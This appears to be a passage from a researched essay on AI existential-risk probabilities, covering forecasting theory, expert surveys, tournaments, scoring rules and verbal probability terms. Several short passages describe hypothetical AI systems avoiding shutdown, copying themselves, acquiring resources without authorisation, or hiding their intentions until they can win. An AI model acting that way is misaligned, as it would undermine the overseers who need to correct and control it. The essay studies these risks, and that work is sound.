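Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a government that acts on a probability must be able to explain it to the public, because citizens can't ignore a law as they can a tipster's odds on a horse race. They argue that the state shouldn't limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Their example is a restriction on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. It would burden the people who benefit from these models in order to prevent a speculative harm. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to researchers or companies using the same forecasts.

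They conclude that the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions, so they discuss why estimates might be too high but not why they might be too low. But if a company builds a system that might kill everyone, people who reasonably reject its assurances bear that risk whether or not they agreed to it. Governments should have to justify themselves to citizens, but this applies when they allow something dangerous as well as when they forbid it.

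Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could be confident of this if the evidence is too poor to estimate the risk. The two positions are compatible, since someone can know that seat belts save lives without knowing the death rate on the roads. But a claim about which policy is riskier needs its own evidence, which they left for a later essay.

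Another reader identified a problem that would remain even if everyone agreed on a number. Scientists can calculate the risk from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it, then calculate how much deflection would help. AI risk has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. Someone who hears "10%" therefore doesn't know which safety measures the speaker is assuming. If the speaker is assuming strict regulation, the figure is a poor reason to think regulation is unnecessary.

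Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, is much more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor are, but has some sympathy with their standard of evidence. In *Science and speculation* (2026), Cotra compares science to a court. Judges exclude rumours about a defendant even though rumours are sometimes good evidence, and scientists similarly insist on methods such as peer review and replication. This makes science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming from human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, about 80 years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. Cotra still thinks that governments that relaxed the standard would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write well-designed AI safety rules.

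Cotra disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger itself, and she thinks the slow standard has a serious chance of getting people killed. A randomised trial by METR found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down slightly. When her colleagues tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, participants dropped out or changed their tasks because they didn't want to risk having to work without AI. Cotra hopes that faster AI progress will also produce evidence faster, and that scientists can agree in time to support serious technical standards.

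The comparison with courts explains how someone can have a high credence and still accept that a government needs more than that. Arrhenius is a less helpful example. He calculated the warming from the physics of how gases absorb heat, so he had the kind of theory Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. He is also famous because he was right, and people have forgotten most of the speculative warnings that were wrong.

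### Two theories that fit the same history

Cotra hopes that evidence will bring people's estimates together, but *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a February 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that it may not, even for perfect Bayesians with unlimited computing power. The essay calls a probability canonical if, given the available evidence, it stays roughly the same across all reasonable scientific frameworks. The probability of a huge asteroid impact is canonical because observations of orbits push everyone towards the same figure, but the essay argues that p(doom) is not canonical.

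The example comes from a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that very capable AI would probably kill everyone. Bostrom compared building such AI to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone now alive will die anyway. Yudkowsky replied with a parable that treats it as an incoming asteroid. The essayist builds a framework, or set of basic concepts, from each. Yudkowsky's framework makes it easy to state a theory in which AI systems that pursue the wrong aims cause disaster, while Bostrom's makes it easy to state one in which institutions adapt and prevent it. This simplifies both men's views, and the essayist admits that Bostrom's paper considers every probability of disaster from 1% to 99%.

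If both theories predict everything that has happened so far equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and the evidence does not change anyone's credences. Suppose Anna starts with a 60% credence in the disaster theory and Ben with 5%. If five years then pass without a disaster, and both theories predicted this equally well, Anna's credence stays at 60% and Ben's at 5%.

| | Start | After five years, if the ratio is 1 each year | After five years, if it is 0.98 each year | After five years, if it is 0.5 each year |
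|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 60% | 58% | 4.5% |
| Ben | 5% | 5% | 4.5% | 0.2% |

A ratio of 1 fits a disaster theory that predicts trouble only from systems more capable than any that exist during those five years. A ratio of 0.98 fits a version that gives disaster a 2% chance each year, and 0.5 fits one that gives it an even chance, which is the only version that loses much support. Anna's odds are 28.5 times Ben's in every column because both multiply their odds by the same number. Shared evidence brings their percentages together only when it is strong enough to push them both close to 0% or both close to 100%.

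Statisticians usually expect that enough data will overwhelm any reasonable prior. If the data can't do this, the choice of prior matters a great deal, and the essayist argues that this choice depends on the framework. In algorithmic information theory, a theory's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it, and each extra bit halves the theory's prior. The length depends on the programming language, and the essayist treats the two frameworks as two languages.

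Suppose the disaster theory takes 10 bits in Yudkowsky's language and the adaptation theory takes 15, and these lengths are reversed in Bostrom's language. The 5-bit difference makes the shorter theory 32 times as likely, so the disaster theory has a prior of 97% in Yudkowsky's language and 3% in Bostrom's. If the chance of disaster is 90% on the disaster theory and 2% on the adaptation theory, the overall probability of disaster is 87% in Yudkowsky's language and 5% in Bostrom's. Adding moderate theories may not help, because changing the language can change their priors too.

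A theorem limits this effect. A program in one language will run in another with a translator of fixed length added to it, so no theory can be longer in the second language by more than that length. With five-bit translators in each direction, the odds in the two languages can differ by a factor of at most 1,024, which is the factor in this example. The essayist cites this limit as proof that p(doom) can't be just anything. But the limit is weak, because 20-bit translators would allow a factor of about a trillion, and nobody has measured how long a translator between two views of AI would be.

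Finally, the essay argues that a single observation can move people's estimates in opposite directions. Suppose a company's new model finds a large number of zero-day exploits, which are ways to attack software through flaws its makers don't know about. Anna thinks the model's abilities are growing faster than anyone's control over them, so she gives the news a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of disaster. Ben expects the news to shock governments into regulating before anything worse happens, so he gives it a ratio of one half. Anna's probability of disaster rises from 60% to 75%, and Ben's falls from 5% to 2.6%.

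If news of this kind is common, the gap between Anna and Ben moves up and down at random. Suppose the gap is ten steps wide. If every observation narrows it by one step, ten observations close it. If 45% of observations widen it by a step and the rest narrow it by a step, closing it takes 100 observations on average. If more than half widen it, the gap tends to grow.

The essayist proposes that people on both sides agree in advance on an observable warning sign and on which way it should move their estimates. One suggested sign is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources without human direction. The power grid cyberattack in Hickman's example also qualifies, since both of her imagined forecasters say beforehand that it would worry them more. Such an agreement would help where the sign is more likely under one theory than another, but not much if one theory predicts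 a system that hides its intentions until it can win.

### Does everyday evidence separate the theories?

A commenter on the essay objected that strong evidence is common. People who argue about AI disaster rely on models of algorithms, economics and politics, and they test one another's models against facts from all those fields. The commenter thought the world already contains more than enough information for an ideal reasoner to overcome any prior. Such a reasoner could simulate, atom by atom, a million civilisations building superintelligence and count how many survived.

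The essayist replied that even a large amount of data can't help someone choose between two theories if both predict all of it. Successful theories come in parts, so someone can replace the part about catastrophe and keep the parts that explain current algorithms and economies. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help either, because a reasoner needs to know which rules to simulate, and many sets of rules fit the history so far.

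The commenter has the stronger argument, because the parts of a theory are rarely so separate. Someone who thinks that training tends to give AI systems hidden aims should expect to find some sign of them in current systems. If researchers look carefully and find nothing, a believer can add that the aims appear only in more capable systems. This makes the theory fit the data again but also makes it longer, and by the essay's own rule every extra bit halves its prior. For the same reason, nobody takes seriously the theory that gravity will reverse in 2040, although it fits all past observations as well as ordinary physics does.

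The argument therefore depends on both a likelihood ratio near 1 and two reasonable languages in which different theories are simpler. The essay offers only a "perhaps" in support of the second. It presents as proven that the evidence cannot separate the theories, but the appendix assumes this and proves what follows. Whether the assumption holds for AI depends on what the rival theories predict about systems that people can study.

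The essay's claim that a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors unchanged is clearly too strong. If those years included superintelligent systems, they would be overwhelming evidence against any theory that such systems soon kill everyone. The argument is much more convincing for the next few years, when both theories may predict similar things and the systems about which they disagree may not exist yet.

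### Deciding when a loss is permanent

The essayist's second argument concerns the event rather than the evidence. Many definitions of existential catastrophe refer to a permanent loss of humanity's potential. To estimate the probability of this on a computer, a forecaster would simulate many futures and count those that end in permanent loss. Every simulation has to stop, but a civilisation in ruins at that point might have recovered later, and a flourishing one might have collapsed for good. Any rule that classifies futures after a finite time will therefore get some wrong. The essay includes a proof that a rule with fewer errors needs more information, which neither computation nor data can supply. Two forecasters who choose different rules will calculate the probabilities of different events.

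People living through a catastrophe would have a similar problem. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a dictatorship that uses AI to take over the world and seems very likely to last. Soon after the takeover, people couldn't be certain that it was an existential catastrophe, because the dictatorship might still fall. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly note that if a collapsed society hasn't recovered by some date, that doesn't prove it never will.

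An event may have a probability even if no finite history can settle whether it happens. If a fair coin is tossed forever, no finite run of tosses can show whether every toss after some point will land tails, but the probability of this is zero. That probability comes from a theory of the coin, so a similar probability for human civilisation would depend on a theory of recovery.

If a collapsed civilisation has a 10% chance of recovering in each century, the probability that it never recovers is zero. If the chance is instead 10% in the first century and halves every century after that, the probability that it never recovers is 81%. Two centuries without recovery would favour the second theory by a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. The choice between the theories therefore depends on assumptions about centuries that nobody has observed.

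A forecaster can avoid the problem of permanence by asking about a bounded event, such as fewer than a million people being alive at the end of 2100. Any survivors could settle the question with a count at that date. But the question no longer covers everything that people fear. It leaves out a lasting dictatorship over ten billion people and a disaster with two million survivors whose descendants never rebuild, but includes a disaster with 900,000 survivors whose descendants do rebuild. Greaves rejects defining existential catastrophe as extinction alone for a similar reason, because that definition misses outcomes that could be just as bad.

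Several bounded questions would cover more, but they can overlap, so forecasters can't simply add the answers. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of human influence, and note that more than one of these may happen. If each has a probability of 10%, the probability of at least one is anywhere from 10% to 30%. A bounded question also doesn't address the essayist's first argument, since two theories can make all the same predictions up to 2026 and different ones for 2100.

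Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe by how much it reduces the expected value of the future, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The dictatorship then counts as a catastrophe immediately if it makes a good future sufficiently unlikely. Nobody has to wait forever to see whether the world recovers, but anyone who applies the definition needs a probability of recovery. Ord doesn't require strict permanence either. His definition, quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, includes cases where "there remains some remote chance of recovery". He deliberately leaves the thresholds vague, so two people can use his definition and disagree about which futures it covers.

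### Vague claims and models

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks that vagueness is a problem for the Bayesian approach as a whole. Bayesians give credences to propositions, which are claims that are either true or false. Ngo argues that most claims in ordinary language are true in some senses and false in others. For example, a friend who says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years may never have considered whether this includes a future in which people have engineered themselves into a new species, or one in which everyone has uploaded their mind to a computer. If not, Ngo thinks there is no fact about whether the sentence covers these cases.

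Phrases such as "losing control of our future" are vaguer still. bgarfinkel, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that nobody chose the spread of farming, the rise of states or most other large changes in history, so it isn't clear that humanity has ever had such control. The phrase could mean that even powerful people will have unusually little influence over their lives, or that humanity will miss a rare chance to choose its future. These two outcomes could have very different probabilities, and either could happen even if AI systems did roughly what their users wanted.

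Ngo proposes reasoning instead with models, which can be closer to or further from the truth without being exactly true. A spherical model of the Earth is wrong about mountains but much better than a flat one. In his view, Bayes' rule applies to the special case where people have already listed every relevant hypothesis and exactly one of them is true. Most scientific work is building good models, which the rule doesn't explain. Ngo concludes that nobody should be very confident about superintelligence, because nobody has a sophisticated model of it.

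John Wentworth, another researcher, replied that Bayesians can handle vague language by treating a sentence's meaning as uncertain. They can assign a probability to each possible meaning of "extinct", and the mathematics doesn't require that uncertainty to disappear, even for someone who knows every physical fact. Wentworth added that if someone says a shop is 500 metres away, the useful thing to know is how many metres off that figure might be, which a degree of truth doesn't specify. Another commenter recommended asking the speaker to be more precise.

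Ngo later answered that vagueness doesn't follow the laws of probability. Suppose someone gives at least 80% to "the Earth is a sphere". Every point on a sphere is equally far from its centre, so they must also give at least 80% to "every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre", which is clearly false. But this argument works only because "sphere" changes meaning between the two claims. If approximate spheres count, the points need only be approximately equally far from the centre, as they are on the Earth.

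Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, was more sympathetic to degrees of truth. But he doubted that models can replace propositions, because a model usually consists of equations or lines of code, each of which is a proposition. Ngo agreed that propositions work well inside a model. He was concerned about claims that a model fits the world, which are almost never completely true or completely false.

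For most forecasting, a more precise question is enough, since whoever writes it can say whether uploaded people count. But precision doesn't solve the problem of missing hypotheses that Ngo raises. Evidence that favours the disaster theory over the adaptation theory by 20 to 1 shows only that the disaster theory is the better of the two. If the truth is something neither side has thought of, a probability based only on those two theories could be badly wrong, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much probability to reserve for other theories.

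### Starting at 50% or starting low

If evidence and arguments move people only so far, their starting probabilities matter a great deal. bgarfinkel suspects that some people who are very worried about AI start near 50%. They ask how the world would look different if AI weren't going to kill everyone, which assumes that evidence is needed to lower the probability. Others, including bgarfinkel, start low and expect to be given reasons to raise their estimate. The two groups can agree completely about the strength of an argument and still disagree about whether disaster is likely.

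Neither starting point is neutral. Starting at 50% relies on the principle of indifference, and starting low usually relies on treating AI as one more technology, so each is open to the objections to the argument behind it. Some arguments for a high starting point count the possible aims that training could give a system, but the result also depends on how one counts them. bgarfinkel notes that it isn't clear what a prior means here. Nobody formed a credence about AI before knowing anything relevant, so people may also disagree about which facts their starting figure already includes.

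The difficulty of analysing AI may explain part of the worry about it. bgarfinkel suggests that when people first hear of a possible threat to humanity's survival, 10% is often a reasonable reaction, and that clear analysis would reduce the worry in about nine cases out of ten. Climate scientists can narrow their estimates because they have tested models and records of past temperature changes, whereas people who study misaligned AI rely on analogies, abstract arguments and systems that may differ greatly from future ones. If ten threats all began at 10%, most of those that scientists could analyse would fall towards zero, while the others would stay near 10% and rise to the top of the list.

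This is consistent with taking AI more seriously than the other threats. A 10% credence can reflect a 90% chance that better understanding would nearly eliminate the worry and a 10% chance that it would nearly confirm the worry. Bad news remains possible until someone gains that understanding, whereas scientists have mostly ruled it out for the threats they have analysed.

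## What surveys and forecasting tournaments show

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), it invited about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. It asked 1,321 of them how likely progress in AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

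### How the question changes the answer

The question has no deadline, and it combines extinction with a permanent loss of power that people might survive. AI Impacts also tried other wordings, and between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the wording. Answers were highest among those asked about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, twice the median for the general question, although losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. Different researchers answered the two questions, so individuals did not necessarily contradict themselves, but as a group they gave the narrower event a higher probability.

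The dates researchers gave also depended on how the question was framed. In the 2023 round, they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance moved to 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

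About 86% of the people invited did not take part. One of them, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions were written from a doomer's point of view. If other sceptics declined for the same reason, the survey overstates how worried researchers are. AI Impacts defends its method in an *FAQ*, arguing that misconceptions have led people to underrate it. Even if the sample is biased, about 500 published researchers (38% of the 1,321 who answered the general question) gave a probability of at least 10%. The survey shows that many people in the field take the risk seriously, but it is weaker evidence about what the typical researcher thinks.

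People may also put a number on a risk they would not have raised themselves. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Most did not mention existential risk. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, since someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about harms that are already happening.

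Some newer surveys give higher figures for much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. They gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if AI development continued as usual, and five if practical safety measures were taken. Their examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and one bad hurricane can cause financial losses that large.

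Other surveys ask what people want done. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) covers a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* covers 111 national security experts. According to the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% of them thought the probability of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed the level they would accept to keep the United States ahead in AI. An expert who would accept 1% and one who would accept 20% could both be in that 61%, so the result doesn't show how probable they think a catastrophe is.

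### Tools or agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience and got 111 replies, mostly from academics. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5 and said how well they knew various technical terms.

The answers fell into two clusters. In one, people expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own, and tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. In the other, people expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. On the statement about turning AI off, safety researchers averaged 1.29 and other academics averaged 2.93.

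The less worried respondents also knew less about AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with many different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Overall, 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which conflicts with the 37% who knew at least a little about it.) Field concludes that teaching these concepts would be a good start to communicating about safety. But the correlation could equally arise because people who are already worried read more about the subject. The comparison between professions is also rough, because about ten of the respondents were safety researchers and most of those were recruited through a single fellowship.

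The two clusters are less opposed than they sound. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field defined AGI as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, and 42% agreed that it is too far away to worry about. At least 19% must therefore have agreed with both statements.

### A tournament that changed few minds

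Survey respondents may spend only a few seconds on a probability, whereas participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had four months. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 experts on various risks and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded participants both for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

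*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the spread of their estimates for human extinction from AI by 2100:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts and superforecasters still disagreed at the end of the tournament, and few participants changed their minds at all, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead both groups to the same answer. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants gave and found hardly any quantitative models. The reasons included a scenario in which an AI cools the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kills everyone, and another in which AI systems leave to look for resources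 in space.

Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters over the experts if they had to choose, because earlier research found that trained forecasters outperform subject experts. Later results from the same tournament weaken this argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and the two groups did about equally well. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also reports no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimate of existential risk, so accuracy on these questions gives no reason to favour either side.

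This test was limited because many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so simple rules such as extending the current trend also did well. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. This supports combining forecasts when people make different mistakes, but the median won't correct a mistake about AI that most forecasters share.

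### Concerned and sceptical forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project that brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. The concerned group began with a median probability of 25% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group with 0.1%. Existential catastrophe included extinction and any collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for a million years. Because the organisers chose people for their disagreement, the gap doesn't show how common either view is.

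The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, started from how rarely anything like extinction happens and how slowly the world usually changes, and wanted strong evidence before forecasting anything very different. The concerned participants, all experts, gave more weight to theoretical arguments that systems more capable than people might pursue aims that conflict with ours. They thought such systems would make past rates of extinction a poor guide. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many of these differences were about how the world works in general and had little to do with AI.

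By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find an AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to one such question to narrow the 20-point gap by about one percentage point. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents the project as a study of the limits of this kind of collaboration.

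The groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. Part of their disagreement was therefore about timing and what counts as a disaster. Someone who heard only the 25% and 0.1% figures might have wrongly concluded that the sceptics thought AI would turn out fine.

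### An hour at Harvard

A third of an audience at Harvard changed their views after an hour-long event, whereas the forecasters barely changed theirs after months of argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at a March 2026 event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then interviewed him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

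The survey used the AI Impacts question, with the added assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Respondents chose one of seven probability ranges. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both before and after the event. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range (midpoints 50% and 70%).

The 20-point jump in the median exaggerates the shift, because the median can only move from the midpoint of one range to the midpoint of another. The mean rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one. Kestin and Soares calculate a likelihood ratio of 3,734 for this imbalance, relative to the hypothesis that people who changed their answer were equally likely to move either way. The ratio is strong evidence that the audience's answers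 shifted upwards, but not evidence about AI.

People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of these 15 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. This is roughly what one would expect if people were responding to arguments, since the experts had presumably heard them already. But respondents may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and no comparison group heard a sceptic for the same hour. Respondents had also chosen to attend an event with that title, and their median estimate was ten times the AI researchers' before anyone spoke.

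### Agreement among 241 language models

In November 2026, language models gave very similar answers to the AI Impacts question. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the question to 241 models from 33 developers, using its original wording. Each model also gave a 90% confidence interval for the probability, chose a likely cause from four options and wrote a short explanation. The models had no web access. Kauk asked everything five times and averaged the answers.

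The models' median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the 1,321 human researchers, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Averaging over five runs narrows the spread among models, but only by about a fifth. The models chose loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers.

The agreement among these models is less impressive than the same agreement would be among 241 independent experts who had studied the evidence, because the models learned from much of the same text. That text probably included published p(doom) estimates and the AI Impacts results, and 18% of the models' explanations included mentions of surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers trained the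 models to respond.

Whether the true risk were 1% or 50%, the models' answers would still be based on the same articles and would probably still be about 10%. Their agreement is about equally probable in either case (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so it should hardly change anyone's credence. The articles may contain good evidence, but a person who has already taken them into account would count that evidence twice by adding the models' answers.

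Two of Kauk's findings are harder to explain as simple averaging. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. More reasoning before answering barely changed the estimate, but it raised the upper end of the models' ranges. Kauk suggests that capable models' estimates may reflect some information about their own abilities. Another possible explanation is that these models have learned more of the detailed literature on AI risk, much of it written by people who are worried about that risk. Newer models' estimates were closer together but no higher, which could come from better knowledge or from more similar training data. Kauk proposes testing this by removing published estimates from a model's training text and checking whether its estimate is still 10%.

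### Scoring a forecast

If agreement is poor evidence, perhaps a good record is better. Forecasters usually score a record with the squared distance used above for the Ukraine forecasts, called the Brier score, or with the logarithmic score:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

logarithmic score = ln(probability given to what happened)

In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30%. If AI does solve one by then, the 81% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.04 and a logarithmic score of −0.21, while the 30% forecast will get 0.49 and −1.20. Both scores are better the closer they are to zero.

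Under both scores, forecasters can expect to do best by stating the probability they believe. If the true probability is p and a forecaster says q, the expected Brier score is worse than the best possible by (q − p)². Saying 1% for an event with a one in a million chance therefore worsens the expected score by about 0.0001, even though the forecast is 10,000 times too high. Saying 45% for a fair coin worsens it by 0.0025, which is 25 times as much. Under the logarithmic score, the first error has the larger expected penalty, about 0.010 compared with 0.005 for the coin.

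### A perfect forecaster and a cautious one

Narayanan and Kapoor use this weakness to argue that a forecaster's record can't show who is right about extinction. They imagine a forecaster, F, who knows the true probability of every event. A second forecaster, G, knows them too but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one in a million chance. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they find that each forecaster would have to make around a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score, and a trillion for a better Brier score. They conclude that a forecaster's habit of overestimating rare events is "simply empirically undetectable".

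These figures are approximate because their calculation leaves out constants. With the constants included, they are about two billion and two trillion. Both calculations also assume that F and G forecast different events. Most of the difference between their scores is then luck, since one of them may happen to get more easy questions.

If F and G answer the same questions, that luck cancels out. Their forecasts are identical on the 99% of questions where the true probability is above 1%, so only the remaining 1% matter. On those, F gains slightly on G when the event doesn't happen and loses more when it does. With the logarithmic score, F's average advantage over all questions is about 0.000025, and the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.005 per question. The usual normal approximation then puts the number of questions needed at about 110,000, or 80,000 with the Brier score.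 These estimates are slightly too low, because only about five of the rare events would happen in that many questions, and a few more by chance can put G ahead. Allowing for that raises them to about 140,000 with the logarithmic score and 100,000 with the Brier score.

The number falls a hundredfold again if the organisers ask only about events with true probabilities below 1%:

| Score | Different questions | Same questions | Same questions, rare events only |
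|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 2 billion | 140,000 | 1,400 |
| Brier | 2 trillion | 100,000 | 1,000 |

A forecaster who says 1% for events that are really one in a million is even easier to catch. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of 300 unrelated events happened. It would take about 30,000 forecasts to catch someone who says one in 10,000 for such events.

Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong that overestimates of rare events are undetectable, but right that ordinary tournaments are very bad at detecting them. Detection would be even harder with real forecasters than with F and G, because real people also make mistakes on the other 99% of questions, and those mistakes would swamp the tiny difference between F and G. A tournament of rare events would avoid this, but someone would have to write hundreds of suitable questions with answers due soon. Even then,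 it would show skill at predicting events like coups and industrial accidents, which may not extend to predicting human extinction from AI.

The logarithmic score also treats overestimates and underestimates very differently. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a score of minus infinity, which no later success can offset. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an unsure forecaster will therefore report a probability near the top of their range. For example, someone who thinks the probability of an event is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should report the average, 0.505%, which is about 50 times the lower figure. But if those two probabilities really are equally likely, 0.505% is the probability of the event, so the score isn't distorting the forecast.

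### Rewarding people for predicting one another

Neither score can be used for a question about 2100 until 2100. The tournament's organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. If the others are trying hard to find the truth, the best way to predict their answers should be to look for it too. Researchers tested the method on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, and the forecasts were as good as those from ordinary scoring.

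The method assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Both assumptions are reasonable for Covid policies, where forecasters could study data on infections. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the first for extinction from AI, because they think extra effort would uncover little evidence. The second became doubtful once the institute published the results of its 2022 tournament, because participants in a future tournament could start from the published medians, adjust them slightly for recent news and expect most others to do the same.

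Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's estimates, might bring those estimates closer together without anyone learning anything about AI. Suppose a forecaster finds a good new argument that the risk is 5%, but expects the others to stay near 0.4%. The forecaster would expect to score better by saying 0.4%, unless they could persuade the others first.

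## How audiences read stated probabilities

US intelligence agencies use a standard scale on which "very unlikely" means a probability of 5% to 20%. An analyst who put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at 15% could therefore report it as "very unlikely". In September 2026 Evan Hubinger gave a number instead, ">10% within the next decade", and news outlets in several countries reported it. Psychologists have run many experiments on how readers interpret such words and numbers.

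### What the experiments found

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has a table that converts probability words into numerical ranges. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people what probabilities these words conveyed in sentences. The largest of these studies had more than 10,000 participants in 24 countries. The European Food Safety Authority summarises the work in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. Readers' numbers often disagreed with the IPCC's, and giving readers the table helped only slightly. Their ranges for different terms overlapped and sometimes put the terms in the wrong order. Readers also interpreted terms for high probabilities as lower than the IPCC meant, and terms for low probabilities as higher.

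People can greatly overestimate a small risk when it is described in words. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviews 24 studies covering 145 terms. On average, people took "rare" to mean a 10% risk and "very likely" to mean 84%, though interpretations of both varied widely. European drug regulators use "rare" for side effects that affect between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 patients, so someone who reads it as 10% overestimates the risk at least a hundredfold. A researcher who puts extinction from AI at 0.1% and calls it "rare" or "very unlikely" could cause the same misunderstanding.

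Interpretations of words such as "likely" vary more between people than within one person. One reader may consistently take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%, according to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. Some studies have found that even one person's interpretation shifts with the context, partly because people allow for how common they think the event is. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* puts typical interpretations of "likely" between 60% and 80%, but that range may not hold for an event with no past cases.

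Official definitions of probability words differ too. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three scales. The European Food Safety Authority uses "likely" for probabilities only up to 90%, and calls a 97% probability "extremely likely". The IPCC uses "likely" for anything from 66% to 100%, and NATO calls everything above 90% "highly likely".

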